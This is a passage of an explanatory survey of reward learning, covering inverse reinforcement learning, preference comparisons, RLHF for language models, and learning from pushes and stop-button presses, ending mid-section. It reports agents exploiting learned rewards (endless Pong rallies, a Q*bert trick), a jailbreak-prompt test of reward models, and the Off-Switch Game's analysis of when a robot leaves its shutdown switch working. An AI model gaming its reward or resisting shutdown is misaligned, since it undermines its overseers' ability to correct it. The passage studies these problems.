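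| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule on single actions | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better than every other model, though its lead over the action-based one was small. The margin method probably did worse because real drivers are inconsistent. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends margin methods when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives, and a distribution when none is.

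Another weakness of the action-based model is that it can give equally good routes different probabilities. If two of three equally good routes share their first road, the model gives each road at the first junction half the probability, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the way back, the junctions come in a different order and the percentages change. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third in both directions, but because it counts whole routes, it also has a problem with near-duplicates.

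Predicting routes is a limited test of the reward because it shows only that the weights describe what taxi drivers do, including any habits their passengers dislike. All 25 drivers also shared one set of weights.

### Neural networks as rewards

The methods so far need features chosen by hand, and most of them have to solve the whole planning problem again for each candidate reward. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, removed both requirements so that they could teach real robot arms tasks such as placing a dish in a rack. A neural network computes the reward directly from the robot's state. Since nobody can sum over all trajectories of a robot arm, the algorithm estimates Z from M samples:

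Z ≈ (1/M) · [sum over samples of exp(reward) / q],

where q is the probability of drawing that sample. The estimate is most accurate when the samples are mostly trajectories with a high reward. The algorithm therefore improves the robot's policy a little, draws samples from it, updates the reward and repeats. At the end it has learned a reward and a policy together.

Flexible rewards make the problem of runaway weights worse. Finn and colleagues found that with small batches of samples, the training objective often became unbounded unless they added the demonstrations to the samples. In the rug example, if every sampled route crosses the rug, raising w lowers the estimate of Z indefinitely, and the demonstration appears ever more probable. Including route B among the samples keeps the estimate of Z from falling below a fixed level, but w still needs a penalty, as before.

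Adversarial methods turn the same idea into a contest between two networks. In Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one network, the discriminator, tries to tell the teacher's actions from the policy's. It outputs

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + p),

where f is a learned score for the step and p is the probability that the current policy takes that action. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log p, so it seeks a high score while staying as varied as it can. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) writes the contest as a single problem, in which the reward widens the gap between the teacher's return and the policy's and the policy narrows it.

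Generative adversarial imitation learning, an earlier method, uses a discriminator without this special form. Once its policy is perfect, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and no reward is left to reuse. Fu and colleagues' form avoids this, but in its simplest version the score f ends up as the logarithm of the teacher's action probabilities, so it rewards the owner's particular turns. After someone moves the furniture, a robot with this reward would do no better than one that had cloned the owner's behavior.

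To solve this, they split the score into f = g(s) + gamma · h(s') − h(s), where s' is the next state. The term h captures which states lead somewhere good, and g is the reward to keep. They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if each action has a certain outcome in a given state and the true reward depends only on the state. A dislike of standing on the rug depends only on the state, but a dislike of sharp turns may also depend on the action. Without such restrictions, even unlimited demonstrations leave several rewards possible. In their experiments, the method imitated about as well as the earlier one and did much better when the environment changed after training. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the hidden true reward, so the teachers were nearly ideal.

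*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) observes that many current methods are still based on maximum entropy. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to payment fraud, alternating between updating a reward and a policy so that the features of the policy's behaviour match those of the fraudsters' demonstrations. The reward is useful because it expresses the fraudsters' preferences as explicit scores, even though nobody wants to imitate their behaviour.

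### Helicopter aerobatics

Autonomous helicopters are among the best-known successes of learning from demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence for reward inference than one might expect. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) achieved the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed, as well as two kinds of funnel, in which the helicopter flies steeply pitched circles. Their reward had 24 features, such as squared errors in position and squared changes in the controls. They recorded a pilot and ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to find the weights, but the weights it tried along the way were often unsafe to fly. They instead adjusted by hand the weights whose features differed most from the pilot's, and reached good ones after a few rounds.

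This exposes a practical problem with the algorithm. Its guarantee covers the policies it has collected by the end, and some of the intermediate ones can be terrible. Running a terrible policy is harmless in a simulator but can crash a real helicopter.

*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) later used the demonstrations to infer the path the pilot had meant to fly. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about 10 times, and the team kept the best flights, typically about five. The algorithm treats each flight as a noisy copy of one hidden path, flown a bit too fast in some places and too slow in others. It alternates between aligning the flights in time and estimating the path. The team could also add the kind of advice a student pilot gets, such as that a flip should stay in one place. The reward then only had to penalise distance from the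 path, and a fairly wide range of penalty weights worked.

With this approach, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres (one standard deviation) during rolls, compared with 4.6 metres for the earlier controller. It flew the "tic-toc", in which it swings like an upside-down pendulum, on the first attempt, after hand-written paths had failed repeatedly. The pilot agreed that it flew better than his own demonstrations. The newer system also had a more accurate model of the helicopter's physics, so the comparison with the earlier controller does not isolate the effect of the inferred path. The reward is also limited to this path and does not specify how to fly any other manoeuvre.

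### Why people demonstrate badly

Even this expert pilot produced only about five good flights in ten. Most people who teach robots are less skilled and have worse controls. A robot arm may have seven joints, while a joystick commands only two or three directions of movement at a time, so the person has to build a smooth motion from separate pieces. As with the spilled coffee, the demonstration partly reflects the controls.

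If some teachers are known to be less reliable than others, the learner can give each a different beta. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes a standard method, which fixes each teacher's beta in advance from a stated level of skill. In the rug example, the first step raised w by 1.76 for a teacher with a beta of 1, but would raise it by only 0.24 if a teacher with a beta of 0.2 took the same walk.

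A lower beta accounts for random errors but not systematic ones. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Kwon and colleagues give the example of choosing between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, yet people tend to take the certain $100. No positive value of beta can explain this if the reward is the money, because the Boltzmann rule always favours the option with the higher expected reward. The team instead used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses differently from gains. It predicted people's risky choices better in their user studies. If the owner avoids the short route because a sleeping dog occasionally blocks it, a robot without such a model could mistake this dislike of uncertainty for a dislike of the rug and raise w.

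A demonstration can accurately show how a person acts and still mislead about what they want. In the 2017 study *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, Basu and colleagues asked people to drive in a simulator and later to judge how an autonomous car should drive. People tended to prefer a car that drove much more defensively than they did. They also preferred the style they believed was their own, although their real driving was usually more aggressive. A perfect inference from their driving would therefore give them a car they did not want, and matching the teacher, which Abbeel and Ng guarantee, would be the wrong goal.

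More demonstrations don't solve this problem. The helicopter team could recover a better path than any single flight because the pilot made different errors on each attempt, and these cancelled out. If drivers all lean towards aggression, combining their demonstrations doesn't remove that bias. Asking people to compare driving styles provides evidence that their own driving doesn't, and later methods combine these comparisons with demonstrations.

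### Demonstrating in order to teach

In the methods so far, the teacher simply does the task well. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model the human and the robot as two players in a game who share a reward that only the human knows. They prove that acting as if alone can then be a mistake for the human. In good solutions, the human teaches and the robot learns actively.

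For example, suppose the robot considers w = 0, 0.9 and 3 equally likely, and the true value is 0.9. The owner's reward is −5.8 for route A, which crosses the rug, and −6 for route B, so an owner who only wants to get across the room takes A. With beta = 1, the robot's average estimate of w then falls to 0.38. If the robot later works in rooms where the way around takes just 5 steps, it will cross the rug every time, and the owner will lose 0.8 in reward on each trip. If the owner instead takes route B once, they lose 0.2, but the estimate rises to 2.16 and the robot goes around in all those rooms.

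If the robot treats the exaggerated walk as an ordinary one, its estimate of w is 2.16, well above the owner's 0.9. In rooms where the way around takes 6 steps, the robot would then avoid the rug when it should cross. A robot that models the owner as teaching can correct for this, because an owner with w = 0.9 who was teaching would also have chosen B.

It is hard for a robot to know whether a person is teaching it. Suppose the robot expects a lesson but the owner is just crossing the room. When the owner takes route A, the robot infers that a teacher with w = 0.9 would have gone around, and it rules that value out. A robot that read the walk literally would still give w = 0.9 a probability of 0.38, and later walks could correct its estimate. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan proved that in any game where human and robot share a reward, the literal reading is more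 robust to being wrong about which kind of human the robot faces, and their experiments with human data supported this. Reading demonstrations literally is therefore safer unless the robot has good reason to think that someone is deliberately teaching it.

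## Learning a reward from comparisons

People can use comparisons to teach behaviour they cannot demonstrate, because they only need to recognise which attempt is better. For example, hardly anyone could steer a one-legged robot through a backflip, but most people can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

The standard model comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It is the Boltzmann rule with just two options. If R1 and R2 are the total rewards of two trajectories, the chance that a person prefers the first is

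P(1 over 2) = exp(R1) / [exp(R1) + exp(R2)] = 1 / (1 + exp(R2 − R1)).

Beta is missing because the learner can choose the scale of the reward, which has the same effect. Chess ratings work in the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. To fit the reward, the learner minimises the loss

loss = −(sum over comparisons of log P(preferred trajectory over the other)).

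Suppose the current reward model assigns total rewards of 2 and 1 to two trajectories. It then predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 0.73. If they do, the loss is 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the totals. If they prefer the second, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient almost three times as large.

In the rug example, suppose the owner prefers the 6-step way around to crossing the rug, but prefers crossing the rug to a 10-step detour. The loss is log(1 + exp(2 − 2w)) + log(1 + exp(2w − 6)), which is lowest at w = 2. A single demonstration of the way around made w grow without limit, but here the first term falls as w grows and the second rises, so the best w is finite even without a prior.

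### Asking while the agent learns

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a neural network to serve as the reward while the agent was still learning. As the agent practises, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward. Meanwhile, the system cuts clips of one to two seconds from this practice and asks a person to compare them in pairs. Supervised training fits the reward network to the person's answers, the agent continues with the updated reward, and the cycle repeats.

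The team averaged several reward networks and mostly asked people about pairs on which the networks disagreed. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a careless click is about as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one. Under the plain formula, one careless mistake on a pair whose rewards differ by 10 produces a loss of 10, which is enough to distort the whole fit. With the 10% allowance, the loss is about 3.

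Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks without seeing the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert, the agent never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

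These tasks all had a known reward, and the contractors' instructions largely spelled it out. For the one-legged robot, they were told to favour movement to the right and break ties by height. The results therefore show that people can pass on a goal that somebody has already put into words. The backflip was a harder test, because no reward existed for it. The robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour of human time, but those answers came from members of the team rather than contractors.

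The timing of the questions also matters. When the team collected all the answers at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless rallies. Its reward network had learned only from early play and gave inaccurate rewards for later play. This is a form of over-optimisation, and asking questions throughout training reduced it.

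### Ranking demonstrations

Comparisons can also make bad demonstrations more useful. Suppose the owner has three recordings of a robot crossing the room in 8 steps. The owner ranks the one with 6 steps on the rug worst, the one with 4 next, and the one with 2 best. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which all three are nearly optimal, so the reward it learns may barely penalise steps on the rug. But a reward that explains the ranking has to penalise them, so its best 8-step path avoids the rug entirely, which none of the recorded paths did.

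*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method built on this idea that applies the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of ranked demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere, which made any behaviour optimal in inverse reinforcement learning, now fails because it gives every demonstration the same total reward regardless of rank. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains on thousands of shorter excerpts, each of which takes the rank of its demonstration. This adds some noise, since a good game can contain a bad stretch.

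The team took demonstrations of eight Atari games from partly trained agents and ranked the demonstrations by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235.

T-REX's high scores do not always show that it inferred the goal of the game. Its largest gain was in Q*bert, where it scored 32,346 against 800, but its learned reward predicted true scores poorly there. The agent had found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge. There is stronger evidence that T-REX inferred the goal in Breakout, Enduro and three other games, where the learned reward also correctly ranked play that was far better than the demonstrations.

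When Brown and colleagues replaced the true rankings with the majority vote of online workers, 63% to 88% of the pairs were in the right order, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

A ranking can show that more of a quality is better without showing how much is too much. If the owner ranks three recordings at 1, 2 and 3 kilometres per hour from worst to best, the learned reward may favour 30 kilometres per hour. Extrapolation is safest when more of the ranked quality is always better, as with points in a game. Otherwise, new comparisons that include the faster behaviour can correct the reward.

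### Language models

Researchers first applied this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to language models for narrow tasks, such as continuing a text in a given style and writing summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions.

Forty contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which answers they would prefer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well with the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, which needed no labels. The steps can repeat, as in the Atari experiments, but most of the comparisons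 were of answers from models trained only to imitate.

Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. InstructGPT was trained on answers written by people as well as on comparisons, so these figures reflect both. It also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text (21% against 41%). It did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but adding some of GPT-3's original kind of training made these gaps much smaller.

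As of 2026, learning a reward from comparisons is one of several methods, alongside direct preference optimization and training on automatic checks. Human comparisons have the clearest advantage where no program can check the answer, such as when judging the tone of a reply or what to leave out of a summary. The figures from 2022 are a poor guide to how much leading laboratories rely on human labels today.

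Ouyang and colleagues stress that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, which is reassuring but is little evidence of what people from other backgrounds would prefer.

### What people judge

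The Bradley-Terry model, as these systems use it, assumes that people add up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. They call this shortfall regret. When each action has a certain outcome,

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)],

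where V is the best return obtainable from a state. The chance of preferring clip 1 is then 1 / (1 + exp(regret1 − regret2)).

Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of reward per step, and two clips start 6 steps from the door. In clip 1 the robot takes two steps towards the door, and in clip 2 it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that half of people prefer clip 1. But clip 1 has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0 and clip 2 has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer clip 1.

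The two models can favour opposite clips. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends before it hits. Another car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Only the scrape incurs a penalty during the clips, so the summed-reward model favours the clip of the car that is about to crash.

To see which model describes people better, the team taught participants a game in which a delivery van earns money for reaching its destination and loses money for each move and for hitting a sheep. Participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended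 to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

The regret model's loss of 0.57 is a modest improvement. It means the model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing. The improvement mattered in practice mainly when there was little data. With random subsets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model more often learned a reward that led to near-optimal driving, while with larger subsets both models learned such a reward.

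One drawback of the regret model is that it assumes people know what the best behaviour would have been. It also requires the learner to compute the best return for each candidate reward, which Knox and colleagues could only approximate.

How people judge may depend on their instructions. Christiano's contractors were told to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and to ignore how the agent got into its situation, which steers them towards judging by summed reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, and that training and interface design influence which they choose. A designer can also avoid much of the problem by showing complete trajectories. The two models agree when outcomes are certain and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, as routes A and B do.

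*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes summed reward. The fitted score for each step is then its advantage, meaning how much worse the action is than the best one available. In the example above, each step towards the door scores 0 and each step away scores −2. A robot that always takes the highest-scoring action will reach the door. But these scores depend on the layout of the room, so if someone moves the door, the robot will head for its old position. The true reward of −1 per step would still work after the move.

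### Pooling answers from people who disagree

The methods so far assume that one reward explains all the answers. When people disagree, the standard method ranks options by their average win rate, which is why adding a paraphrase of one answer could change the order of the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, point out that this is the Borda count, a well-known voting rule. They prove that the standard method follows this rule whenever the answers depend on "hidden context", which is anything missing from the reward model's input, such as who is answering or which criterion they have in mind.

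Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and may mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and mentioning the grant lowers the reward by 1 for each of them, because it is a minor distraction, and raises it by 20 for each low-income user. Mentioning the grant is then better on average, by 0.8 · (−1) + 0.2 · 20 = 3.2. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward is higher for that option by log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39.

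If the grant were worth only 2 units to low-income students, the average effect would be −0.4, and leaving it out would be right. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, so more data cannot help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone. Pooling does preserve that ranking when disagreement acts like random noise with the same distribution for every option.

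The average is not always the right goal either, since it can give a lot of power to a few people with extreme preferences. The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. Someone who likes X best and Y second can help X win by claiming that Y is worse than some terrible option Z.

The proposed remedy gives each option a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, option a has a mean mu_a and a spread s_a, and the chance of preferring a to b is

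P(a over b) = Phi((mu_a − mu_b) / sqrt(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Phi is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, 92% of people should prefer a. If one spread is 3, only 63% should. The model can therefore explain divided answers by a large spread, which warns the designer that people disagree or that some context is missing.

The team tested this on a public dataset in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies. For half the pairs, people judged which reply was more helpful, and for the other half, which was less harmful, but the reward model's data did not include which criterion they had used. For each of a set of "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, the team checked whether the model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

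| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness answers only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness answers only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single number | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution, scored by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution, scored by its worst 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each reply by a value near the bottom of its distribution, not from the distribution alone. This makes sense when one side's objection should be enough to reject a reply, as it should be for harmful replies.

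A pessimistic chatbot may not help the low-income students. If the model associates the disagreement with replies that mention the grant, the low end of the reward distribution for those replies reflects the high-income majority's annoyance, so the chatbot still leaves the grant out. In that case, the spread is more useful as a warning, so that somebody looks into the disagreement and lets the chatbot take income into account.

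### Letting people say more

A forced choice between two options throws away some of what the person knows. An owner who finds two routes equally good has to pick one at random. Christiano's team therefore allowed ties and counted them as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two predicted rewards together. (They discarded pairs when the person said they couldn't tell.)

A more careful model says that people report a preference only if the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold delta. If d is the reward of B minus the reward of A, then

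P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(delta − d)), P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(delta + d)),

and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". Suppose delta is 1 and the robot again considers w = 0, 1 and 3 equally likely. If the owner says that crossing the rug and walking around it in 6 steps are about equal, the robot's beliefs become 0.31, 0.64 and 0.06. With a forced choice, the belief in w = 1 would have stayed near a third whichever route the owner picked. The drawback is that delta has to be estimated too, and may differ between people.

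We can also show several trajectories and ask for the best, and the same choice rule applies. Suppose the owner is choosing among three trajectories: crossing the rug in 4 steps with 2 on the rug, cutting across a corner in 5 steps with 1 on the rug, or going around in 8 steps. Crossing is best if w is below 1, the corner if w is between 1 and 3, and going around if w is above 3. Picking the corner therefore suggests both a lower and an upper limit for w, which would otherwise take two questions. A full ranking gives even more information, since ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons.

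People can also say how strong their preference is. The threshold model can be extended to these answers by requiring a larger perceived difference for "much better" than for "slightly better". Such answers could distinguish a grant worth 20 units to low-income students from one worth 2. But "much better" would have to mean the same thing to both groups, and people who want to sway the result could exaggerate.

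The learner cannot tell from any of these answers what the person was judging. Suppose one robot picks up toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic, and another uses a spatula but drops the toast. It is hard to say which is better overall, and two people who choose differently may disagree only about which fault matters more. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name criteria in their own words, such as speed or hygiene, and choose the better video on each one. A single reward model takes the name of the criterion as an input, so the criterion is no longer hidden context. The model's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over all the criteria.

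The policy trains on recorded behaviour labelled with its score on each criterion. At test time, the user asks for the scores they want. The team tested this on a real robot arm with four tasks: setting a table, plating toast, folding shorts and putting a cube in a chosen bowl. The policy succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 34% for the same kind of policy trained on overall preferences. For most tasks, the team had collected about as many overall preferences as individual judgements on criteria, so the number of labels does not explain the gap. On the toast task, the policy trained on judgements of 295 pairs of videos succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 10% for the one trained on 1,492 overall preferences.

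The cube task favours the new method, because a policy with a single score gets no information about which bowl the user wants. Without that task, the averages are 73% and 39%, still a large difference. However, each method had only 20 trials per task. People also wrote their own criteria only for the toast task, and the team chose the criteria for the other three in advance.

Keeping the criteria separate also let the robot combine them. In a simulated task, the recordings showed both fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg, but only slow placements on the right. Given high target scores for both speed and use of the right peg, the policy placed the nut on the right peg in about 253 time steps, compared with about 392 for the policy trained on overall preferences.

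With several criteria, people needed about half as much time per judgement, because they could make several judgements from the same two videos. But judging criteria separately doesn't show how people trade them off. In the rug example, the robot would learn which routes are quicker and which spare the rug, but not how many extra steps a clean rug is worth. The user has to set this trade-off by choosing the target scores. Torne and colleagues leave choosing these scores automatically to future work.

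All these formats also depend on the system asking at the right moment. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), people shared a virtual room with a moving robot. Some gave feedback when the system asked for it, and others gave it whenever they wanted to. Volunteered feedback better reflected how safe people had felt.

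## Corrections, stop buttons, ratings and spoken instructions

People also react to a robot while it works. An owner who sees it heading for the rug may push it aside, press its stop button, complain afterwards or tell it to keep off. Jeon and colleagues fit each of these reactions into the general choice rule by specifying what else the person could have done and which robot trajectories each option stands for:

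| Signal | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent to pass through the point the push reached |
| Stop button | Press it or leave it alone | The path so far, then standing still; or the whole planned path |
| Praise or criticism | Approve or disapprove | What the robot did; or what the person had expected |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that fit the words, equally likely |

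The choice rule then applies as before, using the reward of the trajectories in the last column.

### Pushing the robot

Many robot arms yield like a spring when a person pushes them, then return to their original path when the person lets go. If such an arm carries a mug too high above a table, the person has to hold the arm down for the whole movement. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) treated the push as evidence about the reward, so that the robot could change the rest of its path immediately.

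A push acts at one moment, but the reward scores a whole trajectory, so the robot estimates the trajectory the person had in mind. It keeps the start and end fixed, moves the pushed point, and spreads the change smoothly along the trajectory. For example, suppose a trajectory has seven points and a push lowers the middle one by 3 cm. If the robot keeps the differences between neighbouring shifts as small as possible, the points move down by 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 cm.

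The likelihood of this bent path is proportional to

exp(w · phi(bent) − lambda · distance²),

where w lists all the weights, distance measures how far the bent path is from the planned one, and lambda sets the cost of the person's effort. Adding up this expression over every possible push would take too long during a movement, so the team approximated the sum. With a bell-shaped prior around the robot's initial weights, each push then changes the weights by a simple rule:

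new w = old w + alpha · [phi(bent) − phi(planned)].

Alpha is the variance of the prior, so a robot that is less sure of its initial weights changes them more. The approximate likelihood alone would favour ever larger weights, much as a single demonstration did. In practice, the person limits the change by letting go once the new path looks right.

Ten people tested this on an arm that carried a cup at a tilt, too high above a table, or over a laptop. They used less force, spent less time pushing and got behaviour closer to the goal than they did when the same arm did not learn. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1. They did not find the learning arm more predictable, and one said that a hard push sometimes made it "fall into another mode". The team had shown participants the desired path. Each task also had only one unknown weight,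 so the robot could not confuse one preference with another.

In simulations by Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (*Physical Interaction as Communication*, 2021), a robot that learned from pushes needed fewer of them than one that only bent its path in response. A learned reward weight also applies to obstacles the robot has not reached yet.

### What a push changes by accident

It is hard to change only one thing about how a seven-joint arm moves. Suppose a downward push lowers the mug's height feature by 0.4 but also raises its tilt feature by 0.1. With alpha = 1, the weight on height falls by 0.4 and the weight on tilt rises by 0.1, so the robot starts to favour a tilted mug.

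Losey and colleagues fix this by assuming that each push is meant to change one feature, and updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. The robot would then ignore the tilt. A later push can still teach it about another feature. In one simulation, the person tended to pull the cup towards themselves by accident. They had to correct the robot on 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, but 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

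The results with 12 real users were more mixed. When both the cup's height and its tilt were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the learned reward closer to the true one. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the tilt better but left the height further from the goal. This is surprising, because that task best fits the method's assumption that the person intends a single change. Perhaps some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot learned nothing from them about height. In both tasks, updating one weight at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, but the study found no significant effect on how long or how hard people pushed.

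A person may also push the robot to correct something that none of its features measure. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes checking whether an easier push would have changed the features in the same way. If so, the person probably meant something else. For example, someone who shoves the arm sideways to protect a vase may also lower the mug a little. A light downward push would have lowered it just as much, so the robot should learn little about height from the shove.

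### Moving the objects instead

When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from a cup next to the laptop, and the robot cannot tell which object mattered. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes changing the scene instead of the motion. The robot repeats the same movement while the person moves objects until the movement is acceptable. The person is now choosing among arrangements of the scene, each paired with the same motion. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain the edit.

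FERRET learns from traces, sequences that run from a bad state to an acceptable one. A trace can show a robot arm moving away from a laptop or the laptop moving away from the arm. FERRET uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a neural network to output a cost that falls along each trace.

The team compared three versions of FERRET with an earlier method in three scenarios, using five random seeds per test. In the scenario with a laptop and a harmless cup, models given traces of the arm could not single out the laptop and assigned a high cost to the area where both objects had stood. Given traces of the laptop being moved, one version of FERRET learned a cost close to the true one. The other two spread the cost over too wide an area, and the earlier method did not connect the cost with the laptop at all. The new kind of data was not enough by itself, because the successful version also received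 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance from the robot's gripper to each object.

In another scenario, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The team used traces of the arm and added traces with a closed cup, marked as showing no preference. The two versions that had done worse with the harmless cup now did best, with almost no error for the closed cup.

The researchers made all the traces themselves, so the study does not show how ordinary users would edit a scene. Outside a teaching session, edits could easily mislead the robot. An owner may move a laptop to use it, or to protect it from a clumsy robot even though they would rather the robot took a different path.

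### Pressing stop

The probability that a person presses the stop button is

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(beta · [R(carry on) − R(stay here)])).

Suppose reaching the door is worth 5, and the robot sets out on the 4-step route with two steps on the rug. The owner stops it after one step, just before the rug. Staying there gives a total reward of −1, and carrying on gives 5 − 4 − 2w = 1 − 2w, so stopping is better if w is above 1. If beta = 1 and the robot starts with equal probabilities for w = 0, 1 and 3, the stop changes them to 0.07, 0.31 and 0.61, the same as after the owner's walk around the rug.

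But this assumes that the robot knows what reaching the door is worth. If it considers values of 0 and 5 equally likely, its belief that w = 3 rises only from 0.33 to 0.44, while its belief that the door is worth nothing rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The robot may therefore conclude that the owner does not want it to go to the door, when the owner only wanted it to take another route. The robot learns from a press that its plan is worse than stopping, but not whether the problem is the route or the destination, or what plan would be better.

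Not pressing the stop button is also evidence of what the owner wants. If w is 3 and the door is worth 5, an attentive owner would let the robot cross the rug only 2% of the time. An owner in another room would let it cross every time, so the robot has to account for whether anyone is watching. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık describes methods that learn from when people intervene and when they don't. Earlier systems often gave every intervention the same penalty, which discards information about what the person was trying to achieve.

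The timing of a correction is hard to interpret. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) considers two possibilities. The behaviour may get steadily worse until the person steps in, so that each moment is better than the next, or it may improve at first and then get worse. If a robot crosses half the room well and then turns towards the rug, the first interpretation wrongly treats its good start as a decline.

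*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that the timing of people's corrections depends on the robot's motion so far as well as its current state. A model with several features of the motion predicted this timing better than a Boltzmann model. However, knowing the timing added little to what the robot could learn about how to do the task.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) introduced the idea of treating the off switch as a human choice, and studied whether a robot has a reason to leave the switch working. Suppose the robot's plan is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the person. Acting immediately is worth 0 on average. Letting a person who knows the value stop the bad plan is worth 0.5 on average, because the good plan still goes ahead. A robot that is certain its plan is good sees no such benefit. Its reason to leave the switch working therefore depends on it being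 uncertain and on the person being reasonably good at judging plans.

### Ratings and praise

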